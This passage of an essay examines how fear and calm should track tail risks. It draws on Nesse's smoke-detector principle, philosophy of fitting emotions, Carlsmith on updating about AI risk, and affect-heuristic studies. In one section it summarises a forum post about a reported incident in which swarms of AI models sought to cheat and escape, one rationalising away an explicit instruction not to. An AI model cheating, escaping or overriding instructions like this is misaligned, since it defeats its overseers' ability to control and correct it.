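Running means a loss of C whether or not there is a lion. If the probability of a lion is p, staying means an average loss of p × L. The impala should therefore run whenever C is less than p × L, or equivalently, whenever p is greater than C/L.

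If C is 1 and L is 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. If an impala hears 1,000 noises, each with a 1% chance of being a lion, it loses 1,000 in total by running every time. By always staying put, it loses an average of 10 × 1,000, or 10,000. Running loses it a tenth as much, even though about 990 of the 1,000 alarms are false. At the 0.1% threshold, the average loss is the same either way, and 999 in 1,000 alarms are false. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls that he couldn't at first believe his own calculations.

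The overall share of false alarms depends on how common real dangers are and how well an animal can recognise them. In one of Nesse's examples, missing a predator is again 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, and one suspicious noise in ten comes from a predator. The best possible alarm misses 0.04% of predators, but 89% of its alarms are false. If the animal could tell the two kinds of noise apart twice as well, the share of false alarms would fall to 65%.

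A long list of failed predictions of doom doesn't show that people were too easily alarmed, because a well-set alarm and a badly set one would both produce such a list. To tell them apart, we need to know how much harm the false alarms did and how much a missed danger would have done.

Nesse's argument doesn't quite show that fear is needed, either. A smoke detector works without fear, and Johnson and colleagues (2013) treat the same reasoning as a general principle of engineering. A calm official could work out C/L and act on a 0.1% chance without feeling anything. The case for fear also needs the premise that calm people usually won't respond to a chance that small. This is plausible, since Sunstein finds that people often treat small risks as if they were zero, but the arithmetic can't establish it because it is a claim about human behaviour.

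### When precaution is expensive

Now let C be 100 and leave L at 1,000. The threshold rises to 100/1,000, or 10%. A precaution against a 1% danger would then mean giving up 100 to prevent an average loss of 10, so it wouldn't be worth taking, though it was well worth taking when C was 1. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) accordingly limits the principle to cases where responding does little harm and missing a danger does a lot. An impala loses little by running from a noise, but abandoning a technology that might cure diseases is a large sacrifice.

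Small costs can also add up. Many towns ban parking next to fire hydrants, although the chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a given day is below one in 100,000. Nesse suspects that towns might be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department.

Precautions against new technologies often give only partial protection, which raises the threshold again. If a measure costs 100 and prevents half of a loss of 1,000, it saves 500 when the danger is real, so the danger must be at least 20% likely (100/500) for the measure to be worth its cost.

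People who fear human extinction can reply that L is far greater than 1,000. If L is a million, a precaution costing 100 is worth taking at any probability above 0.01%. This is a fair reply, but it is hard to decide how large L should be. As L grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero, and even a far-fetched story about extinction would justify almost any sacrifice. Nesse compares his principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they could gain something infinite and would lose very little.

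Investigating a danger can be worthwhile at a much lower probability than taking precautions against it. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 and a precaution against it costs 100, but for a cost of 1 somebody can first find out for certain whether the danger is real. If p is the probability that it is real, investigating and then taking the precaution only if necessary costs 1 + 100p on average, while doing nothing costs 1,000p. Investigating is better than doing nothing whenever p is above 1/900, or about 0.11%. Without the investigation, the precaution is worthwhile only when p is above 10%. Real investigations are rarely this conclusive, especially for new technologies, but the smoke-detector principle still makes a much stronger case for being quick to read a safety report or run another test than for being quick to shut a project down.

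### Old fears and new dangers

Our fears evolved among predators and may not suit modern dangers. Nesse notes that many people with snake phobias live in cities and almost never see a snake. He finds a similar mismatch in heart failure, where the kidneys retain fluid as though the body were dehydrated, which worsens the condition. For most of human history, low blood pressure usually came from dehydration, so retaining fluid was the right response much more often.

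Fear also fades when nothing bad happens. Animals that repeatedly encounter a warning sign without being harmed gradually stop reacting to it, which Nesse thinks is usually sensible. Losing fear this way can be a serious mistake when the danger is a tail risk, because an engineer's fear of a meltdown could well disappear long before she has good evidence that the plant is safe.

Jonas and Anders could accept all this, since they wanted people to work at being afraid because the feeling doesn't come naturally. The philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm raises the difficulty as an objection to Roeser. She finds it plausible that emotions help people judge situations right in front of them, but points out that decisions about risk are seldom like that, and that people's feelings about an abstract case depend largely on how it is described. Roeser (2020), in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*,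 answers that people also have feelings about complex and distant situations, and that abstract reasoning can miss what an event would mean to the people it affects. She concedes that emotions won't be equally reliable in both settings. That concession matters here because nearly everything people think about an unprecedented catastrophe comes from somebody's description of it.

### When fears conflict

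In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb later motivated many of the scientists who built the American one, and so helped create the weapons that Anders wanted people to fear. Germany turned out to be far from having a bomb.

Someone who is afraid of a technology may be just as afraid that a rival will get it first, and the two fears call for opposite actions. Jonas's rule is not much help here, because both actions come with a prophecy of doom. Sunstein makes a similar objection to the precautionary principle, which he thinks can forbid every option, including doing nothing.

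Suppose a company believes that finishing a dangerous system would carry a 5% chance of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 50. Pausing would mean a certain loss of 10, and a less careful rival might then finish first, with a 10% chance of the same catastrophe. (Assume that once either finishes, the other gives up.) If the rival has a 30% chance of finishing, the expected loss from pausing is 10 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 40, so the company should pause. If the rival's chance is 60%, the expected loss from pausing is 70, so the company should go ahead. The choice depends on how likely the rival is to finish, and the company's leaders can't learn that by noticing which outcome frightens them more.

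The company should be especially suspicious of its fear of the rival, because that fear gives it a reason to do what it probably wanted to do anyway. The rival may also be hurrying only because it fears the company, in which case an open offer to pause could slow both of them down.

Animals face a version of this conflict, because one that keeps running from predators may starve. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues modelled an animal's choice between feeding and fleeing in *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (2017). The animal loses one unit of energy at every step, gains two if it feeds, and dies if it runs out of energy or feeds while a predator is present. In this model, it should become bolder as predators become more common, because running away uses up energy and leaves it weaker when it faces the same danger later. Nesse's reasoning suggests instead that it should become more easily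 alarmed.

This result depends on the danger persisting. Trimmer and colleagues find that the animal should readily flee and wait if the danger is likely to pass soon. Similarly, a year's pause probably makes sense for a company if safety research or an agreement with rivals is likely to reduce the danger within the year, and much less sense if the company would face the same danger afterwards with less money.

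## The case that feeling should fit the facts

The animal in Trimmer's model should flee from some dangers and keep feeding despite others. People who hold the third position similarly think fear should depend on the facts.

### Yudkowsky and the hot iron

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, gave a well-known example of this view in *Twelve Virtues of Rationality* (2006). He imagines a piece of iron approaching your face. If you are wrong about whether it is hot, your fear or calm will be a mistake. He therefore advises, "Evaluate your beliefs first and then arrive at your emotions."

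Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Feeling Rational* argues that rational people can have strong feelings. He calls an emotion irrational if it rests on a mistaken belief, or on the kind of thinking that tends to produce mistakes. By this standard, calm needs as much justification as fear. The "caution without fear" that Altman admires would be right only if the facts didn't call for fear.

Yudkowsky also points out that thinking more clearly can make feelings stronger. People sometimes escape a painful feeling by denying the facts behind it, so someone who stops denying them may become sadder or more afraid. If so, becoming calmer isn't a reliable sign that someone has become wiser.

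*Contra this post from the Sequences*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accuses Yudkowsky of a "type error", or applying a word to the wrong kind of thing. A commenter on his essay makes a similar objection with the example of a tap. Suppose you turn the right-hand knob because you wrongly think it controls the cold water, and hot water comes out. Your belief was mistaken, but nobody would call the water irrational. Perhaps fear is like the water, and only the belief behind it can be right or wrong.

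But fear, unlike hot water, is about something. An engineer who fears a reactor treats it as dangerous, and she may be right or wrong about that.

### What makes fear fitting

Philosophers call an emotion fitting if its object is the way the emotion presents it. Fear of a reactor is fitting if the reactor is dangerous, and envy is fitting if a rival has something good that you lack. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish whether an emotion is fitting from whether it is good to have. D'Arms gives an example in *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science* (2016), an interview with Andrea Scarantino. If you have to clean a young soldier's disfiguring wound, it would be kinder not to feel disgust, but that doesn't make the wound any less disgusting. He and Jacobson use the term "moralistic fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that an emotion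 doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it.

Much of the case for calm or for fear is about whether the emotion is useful, not whether it fits the facts. Altman's experience that panic spoils negotiations gives people a reason to avoid panic, but it isn't evidence of whether they are in danger. Even if Jonas is right that frightened people take better care of the future, their fear could still be far out of proportion to the threat.

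Fear can also be fitting when a person is better off without it. Yao (2023), in *The good fit*, quotes D'Arms and Jacobson's example of a brave warrior facing a battle that he must not lose. The battle is fearsome, but fear wouldn't help him fight, so they think it best that he is unafraid. A defender of calm could say the same about the head of an AI laboratory. But unlike the warrior, who knows the danger and has to fight, the head of a laboratory still has to find out how dangerous the system is and decide whether to build it.

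A fear can be reasonable even if it turns out not to fit. Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, explains that an emotion is warranted if the person has good grounds for thinking it fits. If someone blamelessly but falsely believes they have won the lottery, their joy is warranted but not fitting. Likewise, an official may have good evidence for fearing a new virus that turns out to be harmless. Warrant is the fairer standard for people who have to decide in advance. Yudkowsky's iron example is about fit, while his remark about thinking that tends to produce mistakes is closer to warrant.

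Philosophers disagree about how much danger makes fear fitting. Blatter thinks fear fits any "non-trivial" probability of harm to something valued, meaning any probability greater than zero and less than one, which covers almost everything. D'Arms notes that people can choke on cherries, and that if this makes cherries dangerous, the word has become trivial. For him, a dangerous thing has to be sufficiently likely to cause sufficiently bad harm, and knowing the probability and severity doesn't settle what counts as sufficient. Two parents could agree on exactly how often heading a football gives children concussion and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. D'Arms thinks they would be disagreeing about what merits fear. A rational alien without emotions would see no reason to draw a line between dangerous and safe, and would adjust its behaviour smoothly as the expected harm rose.

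This is a serious gap in the third position for tail risks. Two officials might agree that a technology has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, yet only one of them is afraid. Telling them to feel what the facts merit doesn't settle which of them is right. Olson (2023), reviewing D'Arms and Jacobson's book *Rational Sentimentalism*, complains that it remains unclear how anyone can justify conclusions about what is fitting. The officials could copy the alien and just compare costs and expected losses, but then they wouldn't need to settle what to feel.

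### Matching feelings to enormous stakes

As Anders argued, people can't feel enough to match the largest dangers. Some people treat their mood as a gauge of how the world is doing, and feel guilty if news of an earthquake doesn't make them grim enough. Suppose a person can distinguish twelve degrees of grimness, with the first for a single death and the twelfth for the deaths of all eight billion people alive. Each step would have to cover roughly an eightfold increase in deaths, so a disaster that killed 500 people would feel the same as one that killed 70.

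One solution is to stop using mood as a gauge. On this view, grimness is for getting through hard work, so people should become grim when a task requires it and relax when they can. They can believe that civilisation is in deep trouble, work hard to help, and still enjoy a picnic. This is good advice for most people, since a member of the public protects nobody by feeling terrible about AI all day. It offers less relief to someone who runs an AI laboratory, because the danger is part of their task.

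The advice is to feel what is useful, but D'Arms thinks most people also want their feelings to fit the facts. Someone who laughed sincerely at the boss's joke might later realise it wasn't very funny. They could be glad they pleased the boss and still wish they had been more discriminating. Similarly, an official might be glad they stayed calm through a crisis but a little disturbed that they hadn't been afraid.

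### The near enemy of equanimity

Buddhist writers judge calm partly by what the calm person can see. *An Analysis of the Six Sense-Media*, an early discourse, describes the equanimity of a foolish, untaught person who is "blind to danger". The *Visuddhimagga*, a fifth-century manual of Buddhist practice, calls this the "equanimity of unknowing" and classes it as the near enemy of real equanimity. People confuse the two because both ignore faults and virtues. The far enemies are greed and resentment, which are hard to mistake for equanimity. The manual says equanimity succeeds when resentment and approval subside, and fails when it turns into the ignorant kind.

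These writers were mainly thinking of spiritual danger, such as the harm of clinging to pleasant things, so they offer no guidance on running a reactor. But their distinction is useful there too. One director may be calm because she has never thought about how the plant could fail, and another may be calm after thinking about it for years. They could look identical in a meeting, but only the second could list many ways the plant might fail.

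Asking a director to list what could go wrong wouldn't reveal whether she cares about the danger. Yao argues that people come to feel the right way only if they both see the right things and are devoted to them. On this view, if a director could list every possible failure but didn't care who died, her feelings would still be wrong in some way.

The aim of Buddhist equanimity is to stay balanced whatever the facts are, which differs somewhat from having feelings that fit the facts. The two ideals share only the requirement that a person's calm shouldn't depend on overlooking something.

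### Rehearsing misfortune

The Stoics practised imagining dangers in advance. After a fire destroyed Lyons, the Roman philosopher Seneca wrote that people should consider "not what is wont to happen, but what can happen" (quoted in Daily Stoic's *You Must Run War Games*). Elsewhere he told his readers to rehearse exile, torture, war and shipwreck in their minds. Modern writers call this *premeditatio malorum*, the premeditation of evils.

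Seneca's exercise of imagining disasters suits tail risks well. Someone who has spent thirty quiet years at a plant knows what usually happens there, and the exercise makes them think about what hasn't happened yet. Jonas also wanted people to imagine disasters, but he wanted to make them more afraid, whereas Seneca hoped to make them less afraid. In *Letter 24*, Seneca argues that without the frightening whips and racks, pain is only what people endure in gout and childbirth. It will be mild if he can bear it, he reasons, and short if he can't.

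That may help someone who is facing their own pain, but it shouldn't console a director whose plant might kill other people. Like Jonas's exercise, it also ignores how likely each misfortune is. Seneca himself wrote that "we suffer more often in imagination than in reality", in a letter on groundless fears quoted in Brain Pickings' *A Stoic’s Key to Peace of Mind* (2017). Daily Stoic's *Don’t Borrow Suffering* answers that he recommended preparing for misfortune but never recommended worrying about it. One way to tell preparation from worry is to see whether the rehearsal ever leads to a decision, such as ordering a second valve.

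### Whether feelings add anything to beliefs

Yudkowsky's advice to settle beliefs before emotions leads to the main difficulty with the third position, which is that emotions may help form beliefs. If an engineer's fear simply follows from her estimate of the danger, she can calm down without losing any information. But if the fear helps her form the estimate, calming down changes the evidence she has. Whether her estimate gets better or worse then depends on how reliably her fear tracked the danger.

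Fear doesn't always come from beliefs. As Olson notes, many people with an excessive fear of flying know that a plane crash is much less likely than a car crash. Their fear evidently has some other source, though not a very accurate one. A feeling can also be evidence about something other than its apparent object. *Generalized Hangriness*, by johnswentworth, compares emotions in general to "hangriness", the anger of a hungry person, which is poor evidence that a colleague has behaved badly but quite good evidence that the person needs to eat.

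Commenters on Yudkowsky's *Feeling Rational* raised this difficulty. One, citing Damasio among others, argued that people couldn't form judgments about the world at all without emotion. A reply that appears to be Yudkowsky's own separates two roles that a single emotion can play. It may help a person perceive what is true, but as a motive it shouldn't affect what they believe. An engineer's unease might draw her attention to an odd figure in a report, which is a good reason to check it. If the unease also makes her hope the figure is a misprint, that hope isn't evidence that it is one.

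Ideally, equanimity would remove wishful thinking but preserve the feeling that something may be wrong. A calm engineer might come close to this if she used her first feeling of alarm, perhaps by writing down what caused it before it faded. But unease that lasts through a week of checking is probably more informative, and she may never feel it. How much any such feeling should change her risk estimate depends on how much more often she has it when something is wrong than when nothing is.

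### Arguments that don't feel real

People can believe in a danger for years without feeling it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). When he first heard about the danger from AI in 2013, he laughed and asked if it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later came to think the argument was strong enough to take seriously, but the danger still felt abstract. He could picture the charred cities of a nuclear war, but when he tried to imagine tiny robots while thinking about AI, he couldn't.

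Carlsmith used to treat his gut-level doubts as an important sign that his considered view should be more sceptical. He now gives them less weight, partly because gut feelings can be obviously wrong. Many people don't feel that they will ever die, which is no evidence that they won't. Young men have gone to war knowing that some of their friends would die, and were still shocked when it happened. Carlsmith himself felt a gut-level surprise at AI models that he had expected in the abstract.

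He argues that people who can predict becoming more worried should often be more worried already. In one example, a person thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote, will be "scary smart". They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their overall figure is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 18%. But if they would raise the 20% to 50% once they saw a scary-smart GPT-6, and they trust that reaction, their overall figure should already be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%.

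Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is built (5/65). He realised that he expected to be more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant when faced with machines more intelligent than humans, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

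Becoming more worried over time isn't always a mistake. In an example Carlsmith borrows from the AI researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying starts at 8%. If you pass the first mile without seeing a sign, it rises to 10%, and you could have predicted that it probably would. But you would need further evidence to raise it to 50%.

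All this assumes that a person's later fear will be trustworthy. Carlsmith accepts that it sometimes won't be, since somebody with a flying phobia shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash today just because they will panic on the plane. He still tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more. He also thinks a soldier on the ground understands what a casualty means better than a journalist who has the right count. This is persuasive about how bad a disaster would be, but less so about how likely one is, which is what his percentages measure.

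### A late change of feeling

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post from September 2026, describes a sudden change of this kind. Its writer works for an AI safety organisation. In 2022 they read an essay predicting doom and found it intellectually convincing, but it didn't feel very real and they did little about it. They later put the chance of doom at 5–15%, mostly by feel, and scoffed at the idea that an AI would decide to escape during a laboratory evaluation.

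Then the AI company Hugging Face disclosed an incident involving swarms of OpenAI models. In the author's account, the models looked for ways to cheat and escape, and one of them rationalised away an explicit instruction not to do so. The author now thinks a serious loss of control will happen by default unless society responds.

The author now thinks their doubt had been a "protective emotional buffer". Losing it left them scared, but also clearer and less conflicted, because they no longer had to reconcile the argument with a deep sense that nothing like this could happen. A commenter recognised the same split between thought and feeling. For them, a report about Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had brought the two together.

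The author did have some new evidence. They had learned of escape attempts of a kind they once thought ridiculous, and had concluded that OpenAI behaved more recklessly than they had thought possible. But they attributed part of the change to how vivid the incident was, and vividness doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

A rough calculation can help separate these influences. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and thinks an incident like this is 90% likely if the world is heading for catastrophe and 30% likely if it isn't. Once it happens, Bayes' rule gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. If their estimate instead rises to 60%, the incident justifies less than a third of the increase. They may finally be giving old arguments the weight they deserved, or they may be overreacting to a frightening story, as Americans did in the summer of the shark. They can't tell which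 by how strongly they feel, because either would feel like suddenly recognizing the danger.

They would do better to reread the old arguments for what they had been discounting. If they find a good argument they had ignored only because it felt unreal, the larger change was overdue. If they find nothing, they should probably come down towards 25%. Carlsmith adds that people shouldn't keep a low estimate just to be consistent, and that if the old number was wrong, it is best to say "oops" and change it.

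Some people worry about being too calm. One person concerned about AI wondered if their lack of strong emotion meant they were lying to themselves about believing in the danger. To test this, they pictured the catastrophe, and felt something closer to a calm, meditative sadness than to panic. This is a reasonable check for indifference, since someone who didn't care would presumably have felt nothing, but it can't show whether the person's estimate of the danger is right. Carlsmith also cautions that making doom vivid isn't always productive.

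The September post's author reconsidered after a jolt of fear. Someone who has learned to let such jolts pass quickly may need another way to notice that they have been discounting an argument, such as writing down in advance which events would change their mind.

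## Do feelings about a technology track its danger?

The better someone's feelings track danger, the more they lose by letting sudden alarm pass. Psychologists have mostly studied the link between feelings and danger by looking at affect, the sense that something is good or bad. Calm people have this sense too, so becoming calm doesn't by itself stop anyone from relying on it.

### How one feeling sets two judgments

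Few people could work out how risky nuclear power is. According to *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000), they rely on their overall feeling about it instead. Over a lifetime, people attach good and bad feelings to images, words and memories, which together give them a quick impression of almost anything. People with a good impression of nuclear power judge its risks to be low and its benefits high, while those with a bad impression judge the opposite.

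If this account is right, people should see less risk in technologies they consider more beneficial. Actual risk and benefit more often rise together, if they are related at all. A very useful technology may be safe or dangerous, but a useless one is unlikely to be very dangerous, because people would have banned it if it were. Yet people tend to rate smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as the reverse.

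That pattern alone doesn't prove that feelings are responsible. People asked about risk might be answering a different question, such as whether the technology is worth having overall. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to find out.

In the first study, 54 psychology students in Australia rated 23 activities and technologies, from bicycles to chemical plants, for risk and for benefit. About half had roughly five seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit. The researchers expected hurried students to rely more on their feelings. For each item, they checked whether students who saw more benefit also saw less risk. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. For chemical plants, the correlations were −0.62 and −0.10, respectively.

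The study was small, and the difference was less clear when the researchers looked at each student's ratings across all the items (−0.45 against −0.33). But if the finding is right, slowing down helps, which is encouraging for people who have months to decide about a reactor.

The second experiment changed people's impressions directly. In it, 213 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. Each student read only about risks or only about benefits, described as either high or low. One passage explained that nuclear plants have federal regulators on site and are built to resist accidents. After students read it, their average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage hadn't mentioned any benefits.

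Individual students' ratings were less predictable than the averages. The passages shifted the intended rating only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the opposite direction in 45% of cases, didn't change in 31% and moved in the same direction in 23%. The affect heuristic is a tendency, and many people didn't show it on a given question.

### What held up in the replication

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They used the same passages and better statistics. Averaged over the three technologies, the ratings changed as follows:

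| What people read | What they had read nothing about | Average change in that rating |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefits | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefits | +0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Risks | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risks | −0.14 |

The inverse relation held for all three technologies, except that people who read that a technology had few benefits did not judge it riskier. The original experiment had the same exception for nuclear power and food preservatives. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of low benefits may be too dull to change how people feel, or that people have some idea that useless technologies are seldom dangerous.

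This exception could matter a lot for a new technology, because praise for its benefits makes people think it is safer, and a later correction might not undo that effect. This is a guess, since nobody in these experiments read the praise and then the correction, but it would be easy to test.

The American participants also reported how pleasant they felt. The inverse relation was slightly stronger among those in a better mood, which hints that a pleasant calm might make people rely more on their feelings. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the effect was small, few participants felt bad, and an earlier experiment found that a bad mood also strengthens the relation.

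Neither version of the experiment shows that feelings cause the pattern. The researchers changed what participants read, measured their ratings, and inferred that feelings linked the two. Participants might instead have reasoned that a well-regulated industry is probably also useful, or taken "risky" to mean roughly "bad".

Another explanation is that people create the pattern by comparing the two scales as they fill them in. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, tested this with 575 Swedish adults and 64 activities. Some people rated only the risks and others only the benefits, so nobody in these groups could compare the two. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.86, almost the same as the −0.85 for people who rated both.

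That rules out the comparison, but it isn't good evidence of bias. Their list runs from cocaine and shoplifting to drinking water and reading, and the riskier activities on such a list often are less beneficial. The Oregon passages are better evidence, because students changed their minds about benefits without learning anything about them.

### How well dread matches death rates

A feeling can influence a judgment and still be accurate. To check its accuracy, researchers need dangers whose real size they know. In *How Do People Judge Risks* (2012), Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann used causes of death. They compared two shortcuts people might take when guessing which of two causes kills more people: picking the one they dread more, or picking the one that has killed more people they know.

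They first asked 33 students in Basel to judge every possible pair of 24 cancers. Where both shortcuts gave an answer, the number of deaths a student could recall predicted 74% of the student's choices, while dread predicted 54%, which is close to chance. Recall also identified the deadlier cancer about 71% of the time, compared with 49% for dread. For example, the students dreaded bone cancer more than lung cancer, but lung cancer killed more than seventy times as many people in Switzerland.

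Dread tracked death tolls much better in a second study, in which 85 students judged 41 very different causes of death, including lightning, homicide and heart disease. The more dreaded cause was the deadlier one in 77% of cases, compared with 82% for recall. Dread evidently works quite well for telling lightning from heart disease, but not for telling one cancer from another. The students still made some large mistakes, such as dreading homicide far more than asthma, which killed about twice as many people.

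Dread mattered more when Pachur and colleagues asked how much the government should spend to prevent a single death from each cause. It predicted those answers about as well as recall did. So people may want to spend more on a frightening danger than on an equally deadly but less frightening one, even when they know the death rates.

Both studies measured dread and recall without changing either, so they can't show which one caused the judgments. Efendic and colleagues mention later research in which prompting people to recall cases had a stronger effect than changing their feelings.

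Nobody can recall deaths from an unprecedented catastrophe. In Pachur and colleagues' second study, about a third of the students seemed to judge risks by the deaths they could recall, and to use dread only when they couldn't decide that way. Another third seemed to combine the two. If people judge new technologies the same way, they rely most on dread when nobody has been able to check whether it is accurate.

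### Small chances and enormous harms

With tail risks, feelings seem to misjudge both the chance and the harm, and in opposite directions.

Sunstein's argument about frightened voters relies on experiments like one by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people what they would pay to avoid various chances of losing $20 or of getting a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical answers were:

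| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance rises 99-fold, from the first column to the second, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing the money but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. Slovic and colleagues take a plausible explanation from Loewenstein's work, which is that people picture the outcome and react to the picture. The picture of a shock is much the same whether the chance is 1% or 99%, so people respond to the possibility of a shock and mostly ignore its probability.

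But the shocks were imaginary. In *A shocking experiment*, people chose between lotteries with real electric shocks, and they weighed probabilities in a similar way to people in earlier studies who chose between lotteries for money. This casts doubt on the idea that a frightening outcome makes people much worse at weighing probabilities. It doesn't show that they judge shocks sensibly, because people tend to give small chances too much weight with money as well.

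Feelings have the opposite problem with large harms. Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, argues that good people so often ignore genocide because they can't feel large numbers, which he calls psychic numbing. He quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said, "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million." Szent-Györgyi said he would risk his life for one suffering man but could talk impersonally about a nuclear war that killed 100 million people.

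Slovic compares the way people respond to deaths to the way they perceive brightness. A candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room and almost none in a sunny one. The first death in a disaster feels terrible, but people barely register the difference between 570 deaths and 670. If every life counts equally, those hundred extra deaths are a hundred times as bad as the first. Slovic adds that very large losses might deserve even more weight, because they can threaten a society's survival.

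In a separate paper on the affect heuristic, Slovic (2007) describes an experiment in which different groups rated their support for an airport safety measure from 0 to 20. Support averaged 10.4 when the measure would save 150 lives and 13.6 when it would save 98% of 150 lives. The second measure would save fewer people, but 98% is obviously close to the best possible result, whereas it's hard to judge how good 150 is by itself.

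A rough calculation shows how the two errors combine. Suppose someone feels a 1% chance of a loss half as strongly as a certain loss, and feels each tenfold increase in deaths as only one and a half times as bad. The baseline is the certain loss of 1,000 lives.

A 1% chance of losing 10,000 lives means 100 deaths on average, a tenth as bad as the standard, but to this person it feels three-quarters as bad (0.5 × 1.5). A 1% chance of losing a billion lives means ten million deaths on average, 10,000 times as bad as the standard, but it feels only about six times as bad (0.5 × 1.5^6). This person would therefore worry too much about a moderate industrial accident and far too little about a global catastrophe.

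I made these numbers up, and other numbers would move the crossover. But if feelings work roughly like this, Sunstein and Anders could both be right. The shark attacks Sunstein discussed killed few people, so probability neglect was the larger error. Anders was thinking of nuclear war, where numbing would be the larger error.

Anders wanted people to close the gap by forcing themselves to feel more. Slovic also hopes to make mass killing feel more real, but he doesn't think feelings will ever be enough. He wants laws and institutions that commit people to act on a reasoned view of their obligations, whatever they feel.

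### Whether experts do better

Experts know more about a danger than the public, which clearly helps their judgment in some ways. In one study that Slovic and colleagues cite, toxicologists' judgments of cancer risk depended on how much of a substance a person was exposed to. Members of the public were more likely to think that any exposure was quite risky.

Toxicologists use the affect heuristic too. Slovic reports a survey of members of the British Toxicological Society who, as people usually do, rated risks as lower when they rated benefits as higher. They also gave quick good-or-bad ratings to 30 chemical items, such as benzene and aspirin, and then judged the risk of exposure to each at less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to worry a regulator. At that level, every item should have seemed about equally safe, but 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to see more risk in the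 chemicals they liked less, with a typical correlation of −0.50.

Wording can sway clinicians' judgments of how dangerous a patient is. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists saw another expert's estimate of the risk that a patient would be violent, then decided whether to discharge him. When told that an estimated 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused. When told that similar patients had an estimated 20% chance of doing so, 21% refused. The first wording made people picture violent men, while the second made them picture one person who probably wouldn't hurt anybody.

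Knowledge of the particular thing they are judging seems to protect experts from relying on a general attitude toward it. Slovic cites research in which financial analysts judged unfamiliar shares by such an attitude, so they expected the shares they liked to have both high returns and low risk. For familiar shares, they associated higher returns with higher risk, in line with finance textbooks.

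*The Inverse Relation Between Risks and Benefits* (Sokolowska and Sleboda, 2015) reports four studies of people's tendency to see less benefit in a technology when they see more risk. Technical expertise helped people avoid this tendency for hazards that scientists understood well, but not for new and poorly understood ones, such as stem cell research.

This counts against Sunstein's plan to leave such decisions to specialists, at least for new technologies. Specialists may still do better than the public because they know more of the relevant facts. But even with their training, their estimate of an unfamiliar danger may be only a feeling about it.

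People also differ in how much they rely on feelings. Skagerlund and colleagues gave 41 students a short test of cognitive reflection, the ability to resist the first answer that comes to mind. One question asks for the price of a ball if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Students who did better on the test showed a weaker inverse relation, even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. The sample is tiny, and the result only just reached statistical significance. If the result holds up, the useful skill is checking a first impression, which a person could do calmly or anxiously.

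### Feelings about AI

AI is new and poorly understood, so the affect heuristic ought to be strong there. The recent evidence is mixed.

Some evidence fits the familiar pattern in which people see a technology as both high in risk and low in benefit. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) cites a representative 2025 German survey of 71 tasks AI might do, in which people rated deciding legal cases as high in risk and low in benefit to society. This may also be a sensible opinion, since a wrongful conviction is a serious harm.

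Other results fit less well with the idea that one overall feeling sets people's judgments of both benefits and risks. If it did, the people who saw more benefits in AI should be the same people who saw fewer risks. *LLMs for health* (2026), a study of attitudes to health chatbots, found largely different groups. People who had used chatbots and people who trusted institutions saw more benefits, while people with more education and people on the political left saw greater risks. Separate beliefs about benefits and risks would explain this more easily than a single feeling would.

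*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) comes closer to measuring feelings. It distinguishes confidence in an AI system's competence from emotional trust, a feeling more like warmth or liking. People who were more confident in the system's competence saw less risk in it. Those with more emotional trust saw slightly more risk, although the affect heuristic predicts they would see less. But this analysis held confidence constant. Emotional trust may also make people more confident in a system's competence, which could make the system seem safer.

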